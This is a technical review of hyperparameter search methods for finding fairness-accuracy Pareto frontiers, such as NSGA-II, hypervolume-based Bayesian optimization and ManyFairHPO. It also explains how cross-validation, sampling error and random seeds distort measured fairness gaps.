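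Neither result covers the bank-fraud study, which measured fairness as a ratio. For example, if two age groups have equal numbers of legitimate applicants, two models could each wrongly reject 5% of these applicants overall but treat the groups differently. The first rejects 2% of one group and 8% of the other, a ratio of 0.25. The second rejects 5% of both, a ratio of 1. Choosing between the models at random for each applicant gives rates of 3.5% and 6.5%, a ratio of 0.54, which is below the two models' average of 0.625. So with ratios, even random choice does not guarantee a frontier without dents.

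The frontier of a cloud of 10,000 models can look like a smooth outward bulge even if many of the models on it, like F, lie slightly behind the line between their neighbours. This hardly matters to someone who wants one reasonable compromise, since a neighbour will be almost as good. It matters more to someone who wants to read off the curve how much accuracy is lost as fairness improves, because the missing models leave stretches with no points. *A Hybrid 2-stage Neural Optimization for Pareto Front Extraction* criticizes several fairness studies for assuming convexity without justification. The three plots provide some justification, but not enough to assume convexity for a new dataset or fairness measure.

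### Adding a fairness method to the search

If the choice of learning method is a hyperparameter, a fairness method can be one of the options. Cruz and colleagues added exponentiated gradient, which trains an ordinary classifier repeatedly and reweights the training examples each time to move it towards satisfying a fairness constraint. They applied it to decision trees and ran FB-auto 15 times on the fraud data.

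Only one model on the resulting frontier came from exponentiated gradient. All the others were LightGBM models trained with no fairness constraint, and so was every model that FB-auto selected. On Adult, exponentiated gradient reached combinations of accuracy and fairness that no other method reached, but FB-auto still selected other model types more often. Neural networks and plain decision trees arguably gave the best trade-offs there.

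Cruz and colleagues never combined exponentiated gradient with LightGBM, the strongest model type on the fraud data, so their experiment does not show that the method is useless there. They applied its constraint only to a weaker learner, which did worse than LightGBM without a constraint. If they had tested only fairness methods based on decision trees, the resulting frontier would have been well inside the one found by ordinary tuning.

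## 2020 to 2026: searching for the whole frontier at once

The search by Perrone and colleagues needs a limit on the fairness gap before it starts, and the one by Cruz and colleagues needs a weight or a rule for setting one. Users often can't choose a sensible limit or weight. A lender that demands a gap of at most 0.01 doesn't know whether going from 0.02 to 0.01 will add half a percentage point of error or ten, since that depends on the data and the models. Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti gave this difficulty as their reason for searching for the whole frontier in *Fair and Green Hyperparameter Optimization via Multi-objective and Multiple Information Source Bayesian* (2022). Schmucker, Donini and colleagues pointed out in *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness* (2020) that a user who has the frontier can also tighten the limit from 0.1 to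 0.05 without training anything new.

Stating preferences before the search also has advantages. Karl and colleagues note that a search confined to the region a user cares about finds more good models there, and finds them sooner. Robertson and colleagues accept that a constrained search takes less computation when the user knows the right metric and a reasonable limit, but they consider that situation unrealistic.

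### Evolutionary search with NSGA-II

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a list of configurations, called the population, and improves it over many rounds, called generations. The best known one for several objectives is NSGA-II, the second version of the "non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm". In each generation it does the following:

1. It creates new configurations from pairs of existing ones. Crossover mixes the settings of the two parents, so a child might take its tree depth from one and its number of leaves from the other. Mutation then changes some settings at random.
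2. It trains a model with each new configuration and measures the model's error and gap on validation data.
3. It sorts old and new models into fronts. The models that no other model dominates form the first front. With those set aside, the undominated models among the rest form the second front, and so on.
4. It fills the next population front by front. If a front doesn't fit completely, it prefers the models with the most empty space around them.

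The measure of empty space is the crowding distance. For each objective, the algorithm takes the difference between a model's two neighbours on the front, divides it by the range of that objective, and adds up the results. The best model on each objective always ranks first. Among the six example models, C is on the second front, and A and E are the two extremes of the first. Error and gap both have a range of 0.10 on that front, which gives these distances for the other three:

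| Model | Neighbours | Difference in error | Difference in gap | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A and F | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| F | B and D | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| D | F and E | 0.07 | 0.04 | 1.1 |

If the population had room for only five, NSGA-II would drop C. If it had room for only four, NSGA-II would also drop F, because F has the closest neighbours. A weighted sum can never select F, but NSGA-II drops it only when space is short.

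Valdivia, Sánchez-Monedero and Casillas (2020), in *How fair can we go in machine learning?*, used NSGA-II to tune logistic regression and decision trees. For each method they searched five hyperparameters, including the weight given to positive cases in training. Each run evolved a population of 50 configurations for 300 generations, training about 15,000 models. They ran the search with ten random seeds on each of five datasets, but left out one dataset of only 118 people from most of the analysis.

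Their fairness gap was the difference in false positive rates between two groups. Their error was one minus the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates, so a model that gives everybody the same prediction has an error of 1. These are average test results on Adult, with race as the protected attribute:

| Position on the frontier | Trees, error | Trees, gap | Logistic regression, error | Logistic regression, gap |
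|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.182 | 0.072 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| Middle | 0.222 | 0.046 | 0.336 | 0.069 |
| Fairest | 0.358 | 0.008 | 0.662 | 0.001 |

Trees were better almost everywhere on Adult. On the other datasets, logistic regression was sometimes slightly more accurate, but its error rose faster as the gap shrank.

The curve for trees on COMPAS illustrates why a user might want to see the frontier before choosing a limit. On validation data, reducing the gap from 0.125 to 0.026 added about 0.03 to the error, and reducing it further to 0.003 added about 0.04 more. A user who had asked in advance for a gap below 0.01 would have accepted the second increase in error without seeing that it was larger than the first and came from a much smaller reduction in the gap.

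Valdivia and colleagues also compared their trees with COMPAS, the commercial risk score that gave the dataset its name. At the same test error of 0.348, the gap was 0.148 for COMPAS and 0.099 for the trees, a reduction of 33%. The paper reports a 67% improvement, but 67% is the share of the gap that remained.

Fairer trees were larger. On Adult, the average number of leaves rose from 96 for the most accurate trees to 946 for the fairest. Perrone and colleagues had suggested that stronger regularization makes models fairer, which would imply smaller trees. Both findings can hold, because they studied the demographic parity gap and measured plain error. By those measures, a tree that predicted a low income for nearly everyone looked fair and reasonably accurate. The error measure in the 2020 study penalizes such trees heavily, and Valdivia and colleagues think that equalizing false positive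 rates without such trees requires dividing the data more finely.

One problem specific to trees was that many different settings produce the same tree, so crossover and mutation often left the tree unchanged. They therefore added a tie-break that prefers the tree with fewer leaves when two trees have the same error and gap. In these runs, small gaps appeared within the first third of the generations, while accuracy improved until the end.

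### Bayesian optimization by expected gain in hypervolume

With one objective, Bayesian optimization usually trains the configuration with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far. For a frontier, the improvement can be the area that a new model would add to the hypervolume. The search fits one surrogate to the error and another to the gap. For each untried configuration, the two surrogates predict a range of possible results, each of which would add area unless an existing model dominates it. The expected hypervolume improvement is the average of these added areas, weighted by probability, with dominated results counted as zero.

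Suppose the search has found the six example models, and the reference point is again an error of 0.30 and a gap of 0.15. One candidate has an even chance of reaching an error of 0.17 and a gap of 0.04, and otherwise ends up dominated. The good result would add two strips:

- between errors of 0.17 and 0.18, where B's gap of 0.07 was the best so far: 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003
- between errors of 0.18 and 0.19, where F's gap of 0.06 was the best so far: 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

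The sum is 0.0005, so the expected improvement is 0.00025. A second candidate is almost certain to reach an error of 0.22 and a gap of 0.02. It would match E's gap with less error and add 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, so the search trains this one. If the first had a 70% chance of success, its expected improvement would be 0.00035 and the search would train it instead.

This criterion accounts for the shape of the frontier found so far, which a fixed weighted sum ignores, but it is slow to compute. Real surrogates predict a continuous range of results, so the average is an integral that the search has to compute for many candidates at every step. Schmucker and colleagues timed it on three artificial test functions with two objectives. Choosing the next candidate took between 328 and 802 seconds on average, compared with 0.01 seconds for random search. They gave up on a function with three objectives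 after 24 hours. Karl and colleagues describe faster formulas, so those times mostly reflect the software of 2020.

Candelieri and colleagues reduced the compute needed for training. Their search can train a configuration on a small subset of the data. It fits separate surrogates to the subset and full-data results for each objective, and uses a subset result only if the two surrogates roughly agree at that configuration. By default, the subset prediction must lie within one standard deviation of the full-data prediction. The search then picks the next configuration by expected hypervolume improvement in error and demographic parity gap, both measured by ten-fold cross-validation.

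### Successive halving with many weights

Before designing their own method, Schmucker and colleagues compared several Bayesian searches for frontiers with random search on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. After each search had tried 80 models, the hypervolumes were very similar, and random search was "surprisingly competitive".

Their reference point makes the methods look more alike than they are. It lies at an error of 1 and a gap of 1, far from any useful model, so most of the hypervolume is the same for every reasonable frontier. Model D alone has 95% of the full example frontier's hypervolume with that reference point, but 80% with the reference point at (0.30, 0.15).

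Random search is cheap and easy to run on many machines at once, so Schmucker and colleagues built on it. They used Hyperband, which continues with the best third of the configurations at each stage. The difficulty is to define "best" when there are several objectives. Their method works as follows:

1. Give each configuration its own set of 100 random weightings of the objectives.
2. Train every configuration for a few rounds and measure all objectives.
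3. Compute the configuration's score under each of its 100 weightings, either as a weighted sum or with a Chebyshev formula, and keep only the best of these scores.
4. Continue training the third of the configurations with the best scores, and repeat.
5. At the end, return the undominated models among everything evaluated.

The rule is meant to keep any configuration that does well under at least one weighting. With weighted sums, however, some of the 100 random weightings put nearly all the weight on one objective, so a configuration's best score is close to the smaller of its error and its gap. In all six example models the gap is smaller, so the rule would rank them almost entirely by gap, keep D and E, and discard A, the most accurate. Rescaling the objectives to a common range would keep A, but a barely trained network that gives everybody the same prediction would still get an excellent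 score, because its gap is zero. Later versions, which Karl and colleagues cite, rank the configurations by non-dominated sorting instead.

Schmucker and colleagues nevertheless got good results with the method when they tuned neural networks and XGBoost, which is similar to LightGBM, on both datasets. The method found frontiers with a larger hypervolume and more models along the curve than the Bayesian searches did, and it was about ten times faster. It kept this advantage when they added the equal opportunity gap and the difference in false positive rates as objectives.

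They also checked the best model with a demographic parity gap of at most 0.1 against the one from constrained Bayesian optimization, which knew the limit in advance. The table gives validation errors:

| Search | Adult, XGBoost | Adult, neural network | COMPAS, XGBoost | COMPAS, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Bayesian optimization | 0.160 | 0.167 | 0.313 | 0.316 |
| Halving with weighted sums | 0.159 | 0.168 | 0.310 | 0.324 |

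The search for the whole frontier did about as well at this limit as the search designed for the limit. In 2021, Perrone and colleagues, a group that included most of the same people, found that frontier searches produced worse models within the limit than searches designed for it. Early stopping may explain the difference, since it lets a search try many more configurations in the same time. All the errors were measured on the data that guided the searches, so they can't show which search is better when the differences are as small as those in the table.

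### ManyFairHPO: several fairness metrics at once

A search with two objectives still requires the user to choose a fairness metric first. ManyFairHPO, a framework Robertson and colleagues published in 2024, lets the user postpone that choice too. It searches for models that are undominated on five objectives: the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), the demographic parity gap, the equal opportunity gap, the averaged equalized odds gap, and a measure of individual fairness that grows when people with the same true outcome get different predictions.

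NSGA-II works poorly with five objectives. Almost every model is better than every other on at least one objective, so nearly all of them land on the first front. The crowding distance also becomes uninformative, because a model's neighbours on one objective are usually not its neighbours on another. ManyFairHPO therefore uses NSGA-III, which spaces directions evenly through the space of objectives and keeps models close to each direction.

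Robertson and colleagues ran the joint search on five datasets with random forests, XGBoost and neural networks, using ten random seeds, for a total of 150 runs. For comparison, they ran NSGA-II on the F1 score and one fairness metric at a time, which took 600 runs. Every run trained and evaluated 1,000 configurations. They compared the hypervolumes for each pairing of F1 score and fairness metric, and found a correlation of 0.991 between the joint search and the separate ones.

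One joint run seems to replace four separate runs, using a quarter of the computation. But a correlation is a weak test of this, because it mostly reflects that some datasets allow a larger hypervolume than others, whatever the method. A joint search that always reached exactly 90% of the hypervolume of the separate searches would still have a correlation of 1.

The framework also measures how strongly two fairness metrics conflict. The "contrast" of metric i with respect to metric j is

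hypervolume for j after searching for j − hypervolume for j after searching for i

where both searches also optimize the F1 score. A value near zero means that a search for i finds good models for j along the way, and a large value means that it misses them. For random forests on Adult, the contrast between individual fairness and equal opportunity was 0.337, one of the strongest conflicts. On a dataset of law school applicants, the three group metrics hardly conflicted with one another, but searching for individual fairness cost about 0.2 on the group metrics. The reverse cost was about 0.1. Robertson and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the dataset's composition, with 92% white and 8% black applicants and very different shares recorded as qualified.

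Some contrasts were negative. For random forests on COMPAS, searching for demographic parity gave better results on equal opportunity than searching for equal opportunity did (−0.171). Robertson and colleagues attribute this to a single model that was the fairest on every metric, and suggest that combining metrics lets a search reach regions that a two-objective search can't. A simpler explanation is that the direct search missed that model. Both searches could choose from the same configurations, so a complete search for equal opportunity would have found it. Negative contrasts are therefore a sign that 1,000 evaluations were not enough.

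Robertson and colleagues also compared the frontiers with exponentiated gradient, which retrains a classifier under a fairness constraint. The comparison covered 12 combinations of dataset and model type and excluded the Adult dataset, on which a single run of exponentiated gradient took more than 24 hours. They report that ManyFairHPO's frontier dominated the constrained model in most trials for 9 of the combinations under demographic parity and 7 under equalized odds, although the trial counts in their table give 8 for equalized odds. On the law school data, exponentiated gradient won every trial with random forests, for both metrics.

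This test is lenient for ManyFairHPO because exponentiated gradient started only from the most accurate configuration, while ManyFairHPO could choose among 1,000. Schelter and colleagues had criticized the reverse imbalance in an earlier benchmark. The results show that tuning alone can beat a fairness method applied to one configuration, but they provide little evidence of how well the method could do if it were tuned too.

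### What the search space has to contain

A search can only find models in its search space, and the choice of learning method alone makes a large difference. *FairRF*, a 2026 study discussed below, ran the same evolutionary search with five learning methods. Random forests had the highest hypervolume in five of eight tasks, and logistic regression or support vector machines had the highest in the other three. A frontier from a single learning method may therefore reflect that method's limits.

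Within a method, less obvious settings can affect fairness. *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* reports random forests on the Adult dataset with accuracies between 83% and 85.7% and equal opportunity gaps between 4.8% and 32.3%. The number of features available at each split and the minimum leaf size separated the fairer forests from the others. Restricting splits to a small random subset of features widened the gap, and large leaves tend to absorb small groups into the majority's prediction. A search that left both settings at their defaults would miss most of that range.

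A search can also vary the training data. Cruz and colleagues varied the share of fraud cases in the training sample. The class weight in the 2020 study has a similar effect, because it trades false positives for false negatives. *FairRF* (d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues, 2026) alters the protected attribute itself in the training data and leaves the test data unchanged. It uses NSGA-II to tune five settings of a random forest, along with the share of training records in which it flips the attribute, for example from female to male. Flipping half of the records would turn the attribute into noise, and flipping all of them would swap the two groups.

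The search optimizes accuracy and the demographic parity gap with a population of 50 over 25 generations, which takes about ten minutes. The study covers five datasets and eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute, each with 20 random splits. Averaged over the eight combinations, the test results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| FairRF (average of the models on its frontier) | 0.789 | 0.104 |
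| Random search in the same space | 0.779 | 0.122 |
| Random forest tuned without flipping | 0.781 | 0.137 |
| Logistic regression tuned without flipping | 0.787 | 0.169 |

FairRF's gap was about a quarter smaller than the tuned forest's, with no loss of accuracy on average. It was 39% smaller than logistic regression's. d'Aloisio and colleagues report this second reduction as 63% because they divide the difference by FairRF's gap instead of logistic regression's. Random search achieved nearly half of FairRF's improvement over the tuned forest.

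The study can't show how much the flipping contributes, because its search space starts at 10% and never includes the unaltered data. When d'Aloisio and colleagues pooled the models from all methods, an older fairness method, logistic regression with reweighted training data, supplied the most undominated models for the demographic parity gap, even though that is the gap FairRF minimizes.

Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, let a search design the whole pipeline. Their system chooses which records and features to train on, how to prepare them, which learning method to use and how to set it. It evolves pipelines with a genetic algorithm for 30 minutes. The score gives a weight of 0.8 to predictive performance and 0.2 to the average of three fairness measures, so each run returns one pipeline rather than a frontier. A control version used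 predictive performance alone. Five-fold cross-validation repeated 30 times gave 150 pipelines for each version on each dataset. The table gives the averages without and then with the fairness criteria:

| Dataset | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.45 to 0.43 | 0.99 to 0.97 | 0.64 to 0.61 |
| Credit card default | 0.49 to 0.34 | 0.91 to 0.68 | 0.37 to 0.26 |
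| Bank marketing | 0.41 to 0.29 | 0.73 to 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.39 |

The gaps are so large because Simões and Correia compared groups defined by every combination of the protected attributes, such as age, race and sex together, and took the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Some of those groups are tiny. An equalized odds gap of 0.99 means that one group had a rate near 0 and another had a rate near 1.

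They report 14.5% more fairness for 9.4% less predictive performance. A simple average of the changes they list gives 10.5% more fairness for 11.5% less performance, so the loss was about as large as the gain. On the credit card data, the fairness-aware pipelines caught 26% of defaulters instead of 37%. These pipelines probably narrowed the gap between groups partly by predicting default less often for everyone, as did the logistic regression that Chakraborty and colleagues tuned.

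The fairness-aware pipelines trained on about 35% fewer records and 15% fewer features, and more of them used simple methods such as logistic regression. The shares of the smallest groups in the training data hardly changed, so the gains did not come from rebalancing the groups. A search limited to hyperparameters could not have produced these pipelines. It is unknown whether they lie on a better frontier, because the study used only one weight, which Simões and Correia had picked in preliminary experiments.

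Fairness methods belong in the search space for the same reason as any other option. Robertson and colleagues suggest adding them to ManyFairHPO, and Schmucker and colleagues note that these methods have their own hyperparameters, which a search can tune. But each addition enlarges the space, so covering it requires training more models.

### Cost and coverage

None of these studies compares all three families of search on the same task. The table combines what they report with the general assessment by Karl and colleagues:

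| Search | Work to choose the next configuration | Models it needs | Mixed and conditional settings | More than two objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | almost none | many | easy | easy, but coverage gets thinner |
| NSGA-II and NSGA-III | little | many (1,000 to 15,000 per run above) | easy | needs NSGA-III |
| Expected hypervolume improvement | much | few | hard for the usual surrogate | cost rises steeply |
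| Multi-objective halving | almost none | many, most only partly trained | easy | easy |

The best search method depends mainly on how long one model takes to train. Suppose a search by expected hypervolume improvement trains 80 models and takes 328 seconds to choose each one, the lowest time that Schmucker and colleagues measured. Choosing the models takes more than seven hours in total. If a model trains in ten seconds, random search could train about 2,600 models in that time. If a model trains in five hours, choosing adds little to the total time, and a method that needs few models is better. Halving helps most with models that train in stages, such as neural networks, if a partly trained model gives some idea of its final error and gap.

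The families also cover the frontier differently. NSGA-II uses crowding distance to spread its models out. Expected hypervolume improvement favours regions where a new model would add the most area, and these regions shift with the reference point and the scale of the objectives. With random search, the spread of models depends on the search space, so the fair end may be nearly empty if most configurations are accurate and unfair.

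Random search chooses configurations without using earlier results, so a developer can measure any fairness gap after the search and keep the undominated models, as Karl and colleagues describe. A developer can also do this with the records of an ordinary search for accuracy, if they include each model's predictions and the developer knows which group each person belongs to. But a search for accuracy concentrates on accurate configurations, so its frontier is likely to be sparse where the fairness gap is small.

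## Computing a frontier from cross-validated runs

A hyperparameter search produces a table of results, with one row for each trained model giving its error and fairness gap on the held-out fold. If a developer tries 200 configurations with five-fold cross-validation and repeats everything with three random seeds, the table has 3,000 rows. (A seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as a network's starting weights, the order of the training data and often the assignment of records to folds.) Researchers compute a frontier from such a table in several ways, and the choice of method can change the curve substantially.

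### Averages, pooled points and fold-by-fold frontiers

Take three configurations and three folds. Each cell gives the error and then the gap:

| Configuration | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.17, 0.12 | 0.16, 0.14 | 0.16, 0.12 |
| Q | 0.19, 0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.20, 0.06 | 0.19, 0.06 |
| R | 0.22, 0.12 | 0.16, 0.02 | 0.22, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.08 |

The simplest rule is to average each configuration's results over the folds and then find the frontier. The frontier here consists of P and Q, since Q dominates R. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) averages the results for each penalty setting over 20 random splits before drawing the trade-off curve. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) also averages over 20 random splits when it compares fairness methods. Every point on an averaged curve belongs to a configuration that the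 developer can retrain, though the retrained model's results will not exactly match the averages.

Another rule is to pool all nine points and keep those that no other point dominates. Only P in fold 1 (0.15, 0.10) and R in fold 2 (0.16, 0.02) remain. R is worse than Q on average, but one lucky fold puts R on the curve and pushes Q off. A reader would conclude that cutting the gap from 0.10 to 0.02 adds only one percentage point of error. Each extra fold or seed gives every configuration another chance of a lucky result, so the pooled curve tends to improve with more repetitions even when the models are no better.

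Wei and Niethammer pooled the networks from all 100 training-test splits, plotted their test results and kept the undominated ones. Pooling keeps the extreme results, so it doesn't average out the randomness of the split as they intended. Some of their networks are probably undominated because their test sets were easy. Pooling makes more sense if the developer intends to use one of the trained networks as it is, and first measures all of them on the same new data.

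The developer can also find a frontier within each fold and then combine the frontiers. In the example, P and Q form the frontier in folds 1 and 3, and R alone forms it in fold 2. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) describes one way to combine them, called the empirical attainment surface. For each pair of error and gap values, the developer counts the runs whose frontier contains a model at least as good on both. The surface at level L is the edge of the region where this count is at least L. With a single objective, the middle level is the median result.

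These are the curves for the example, including all three levels of the attainment surface:

| Rule | Corners of the curve (error, gap) |
|---|---|
| Average first, then find the frontier | (0.16, 0.12), (0.19, 0.06) |
| Reached in all three folds | (0.16, 0.14), (0.20, 0.06) |
| Reached in at least two folds | (0.16, 0.10), (0.19, 0.05) |
| Reached in at least one fold (same as pooling all points) | (0.15, 0.10), (0.16, 0.02) |

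The attainment surfaces show how much the frontier varies between runs, and Watanabe's software draws them as a band. They work well for comparing search algorithms, where each run is a complete search with a new seed and the question is how good a frontier the algorithm usually finds. They are less useful for choosing a configuration. The middle surface, for example, includes an error of 0.16 with a gap of 0.10, but no configuration reaches that point in more than one fold, since P reaches it only in fold 1 and R only in fold 2.

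### Average gaps and gaps from pooled predictions

The developer can average a configuration over its folds in two ways, by computing a gap in each fold and averaging the gaps, or by combining the held-out predictions from all folds and computing a single gap.

Averaging accuracy across folds gives the same answer as computing it on the combined folds if the folds are equally large. In an example with unequal folds from *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) average 90% accuracy on 10 cases and 80% on 90 cases to get 85%, while the combined accuracy is 81%. Other measures can differ even with equal folds. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz computed the F1 score of a text classifier from four folds of equal size, with only 15 positive documents among 1,504. Averaging the four scores gave 69%, averaging precision and recall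 first gave 73%, and adding up the counts first gave 58%.

A true positive rate computed from combined predictions weights each fold by its number of positives. If the number of positives in each group is the same from fold to fold, each group's combined rate equals the average of its per-fold rates, and the signed gap (group 0 minus group 1) is the same either way. Robertson and colleagues nearly met this condition by stratifying their folds on both the outcome and the protected attribute.

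The two methods can again give different results when the developer takes absolute values, because the average of the absolute gaps is never smaller than the absolute value of the average gap, and is larger when the gaps differ in sign. Suppose the signed gaps in three such folds are +0.06, −0.05 and +0.02. The combined predictions have a gap of 0.01, while the three absolute gaps average 0.043.

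Averaging over seeds raises the same problem. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained classifiers on Adult under a limit on the difference in average scores between men and women, and also measured the signed equal opportunity gap. One logistic regression setting, tested on deliberately perturbed data, had gaps of −6.5, +3.1 and −4.8 percentage points across three seeds. The mean of these gaps is −2.7 points, while the mean of their absolute values is 4.8.

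The figure a developer needs depends on why the signs differ. If the folds are small and the measurements noisy, positive and negative errors should cancel, and the combined gap is closer to the truth. But retraining may produce models that really do differ, some favouring men and others women. A signed average would hide the fact that each of these models treats one group worse. A reasonable compromise is to combine predictions over the folds within each seed, take the absolute gap for each seed, and average over seeds.

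Some folds have no gap to average because the fairness metric is undefined. A group's true positive rate is undefined if the fold contains no positives from that group, and a ratio of rates is undefined if its denominator is zero. In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) trained a support vector machine on synthetic bank-fraud data. It labelled nobody as fraudulent, so they could not compute their fairness ratio.

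Leaving out such folds can make a model look much better. In a second example from Forman and Scholz, a classifier predicted no positives in one of four folds. Its F-measure was 77% when computed from the summed counts, 67% when averaged with the failed fold counted as zero, and 89% when averaged without that fold. In their experiments, summing the counts was the only unbiased method. Combining predictions across folds also avoids most undefined gaps, but the predictions should be final decisions rather than scores, because models from different folds may produce scores on different scales.

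### The sampling error of a gap

Even one gap from combined predictions can be very imprecise. Suppose the held-out data contain 50 people from the smaller group who repay and 500 from the larger group, and that the true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.85. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 500) = √(0.0032 + 0.000255) ≈ 0.059

The true gap of 0.05 is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. The smaller group accounts for 93% of the variance, so doubling the number of people from the larger group would reduce the standard error only to 0.058.

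Taking the absolute value also biases the measured gap upward. If both true rates are 0.80, the true gap is zero, but chance differences in either direction make the measured gap positive. The standard error is again about 0.059, and roughly normal errors have an average absolute size of about 0.80 times the standard error, so the measured gap averages about 0.047. The bias shrinks as the true gap grows. A true gap of 0.05 is measured as 0.063 on average, and the bias almost disappears at a true gap of 0.20.

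Averaging absolute gaps over folds makes this bias larger, because each fold contains fewer people. This is what a perfectly fair classifier with true positive rates of 0.80 would appear to have:

| How the developer computes the gap | Positives behind each gap | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Combined predictions | 50 and 500 | 0.047 |
| Average over 5 folds | 10 and 100 | 0.106 |
| Average over 10 folds | 5 and 50 | 0.150 |

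The same configuration looks three times as unfair when unfairness is averaged over ten folds as when it is computed from the combined predictions. Two published curves can differ by this much just because one study used more folds.

The bias also changes the shape of a frontier. If a model approves 98% of repayers in both groups, chance differences between the groups are small, and its measured gap averages only 0.016. That is just over a third of the average for the model that approves 80% of both, though both models have a true gap of zero. The bias therefore favours near-constant models, which already look fair on most group measures. Choosing the best of many configurations creates an error in the other direction, because it favours models whose measured gaps came out too small.

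In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed that the usual summaries of differences between groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates, are biased upwards for this reason. The bias is worst when there are many small groups. In the Adult dataset, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain one person.

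On average, the measured squared gap exceeds the true squared gap by the squared standard error, so one can correct this bias by estimating the standard error and subtracting its square. Lum and colleagues do the equivalent for the variance between any number of groups. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data with replacement, needs a second correction because resampling adds more chance differences. Without it, bootstrap intervals for a gap can lie too high and miss the true value much more often than they should. In their example on Adult, differences that were statistically significant with the usual measures were no longer significant after both corrections.

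### Steps, straight lines and the area under the curve

After choosing the points, the researcher has to decide how to join them. Little, Weylandt and Allen (2022), in *To the Fairness Frontier and Beyond*, define fairness as one minus the gap. At each fairness level f, their curve gives the highest accuracy of any model whose fairness is at least f. To compute it, they sort the models from fairest to least fair and keep each model that is more accurate than all those before it. They include a model that gives everyone the same prediction, so that the curve extends to perfect fairness.

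For the six models from the earlier example, and a constant model with an assumed accuracy of 0.70, the curve is:

| Fairness required | Best model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.88 | A | 0.85 |
| above 0.88, up to 0.93 | B | 0.84 |
| above 0.93, up to 0.94 | F | 0.82 |
| above 0.94, up to 0.97 | D | 0.81 |
| above 0.97, up to 0.98 | E | 0.75 |
| above 0.98 | constant | 0.70 |

Little and colleagues summarize the curve by the area under it. Here the area is 0.844, of which 0.748 comes from the flat stretch up to A's fairness of 0.88. Removing D, which offers a small gap at a moderate loss of accuracy, would reduce the area by only 0.0018. The unweighted area equals the hypervolume with a reference point at an error of 1 and a gap of 1, so it is as insensitive as the hypervolumes that Schmucker and colleagues reported.

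A weight function solves much of this problem. If only fairness levels above 0.9 count, the weighted average accuracy is 0.792 with D and 0.774 without it. Little and colleagues prove that, for any user whose preferences meet standard assumptions, some weight function reproduces that user's ranking of such curves. One assumption is that the value of more accuracy at one fairness level doesn't depend on the accuracy available at other levels. This assumption suits a comparison of learning methods for many possible users better than it suits a lender who will use a single model, because a lender who prefers D may gain nothing from a more accurate model at a fairness of 0.90.

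The step curve shows only trade-offs that existing models achieve. A lender that accepts a gap of up to 0.05 can use D, which has a gap of 0.03 and an accuracy of 0.81. A straight line from B to D passes through points that no existing model achieves, and the lender can reach them only with the random mixtures of B and D described earlier.

Little and colleagues also draw this version of the curve, and warn that randomizing can conflict with requirements for transparency and auditing. The line is not valid for ratios or F1 scores, which don't average linearly. It also doesn't predict how an intermediate hyperparameter setting would perform, since a model trained with a penalty halfway between those of B and D could fall on either side of the line.

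A straight line may even understate what randomizing can achieve. Suppose B's gap of 0.07 favours men and D's gap of 0.03 favours women. If the lender uses B for a random 30% of applicants and D for the rest, the two differences cancel:

0.3 × 0.07 − 0.7 × 0.03 = 0

The expected error is 0.181, so this mixture dominates E, the fairest model on the frontier. Rivas and Frank observed such reversals on Adult. When they tightened the limit, the average equal opportunity gap changed from favouring men to favouring women for both of their models at all four perturbation strengths. A plot of absolute gaps doesn't show this change, so researchers should record the signed gaps.

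### How much seeds and splits change the gap

Repeated runs usually change the fairness gap more than the accuracy. With ordinary logistic regression on unperturbed Adult data, Rivas and Frank found a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of 76.5% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three seeds. The equal opportunity gap was 12.2 points with a standard deviation of 4.8. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) gives results for 14 training methods on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. For every method, the standard deviation of the equalized odds score was between 3 and 11 times that of the accuracy.

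These figures combine two causes of variation, because each new seed in the Adult study changed both the training and the people in the test set. Each test set contained about 330 women with high incomes, so sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) uses different experiments to separate the causes. One trains a new classifier on each sample of 1,000 people, and another trains a single classifier and measures it on many samples of 1,000.

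In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) retrained a speech recognition model with six seeds and kept the test data fixed. The share of words it got wrong for Black speakers differed by up to 4.7 percentage points between seeds. A bootstrap interval for a single run, which accounts only for the choice of test recordings, was 1.8 points wide. On the standard test set, the same six models differed by 0.04 points, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the variation for Black speakers.

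They also compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio. In a grid of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups and compression for 8%. For the age and gender gaps, compression accounted for about 90%. Enlarging one test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the bootstrap interval nine times narrower but hardly changed the spread between seeds. Using more, and more varied, training data reduced the seed's influence relative to compression. The seed mattered more than compression on 23 of 30 fairness measures with 460 hours of speech, and on 6 of 30 with 960 hours.

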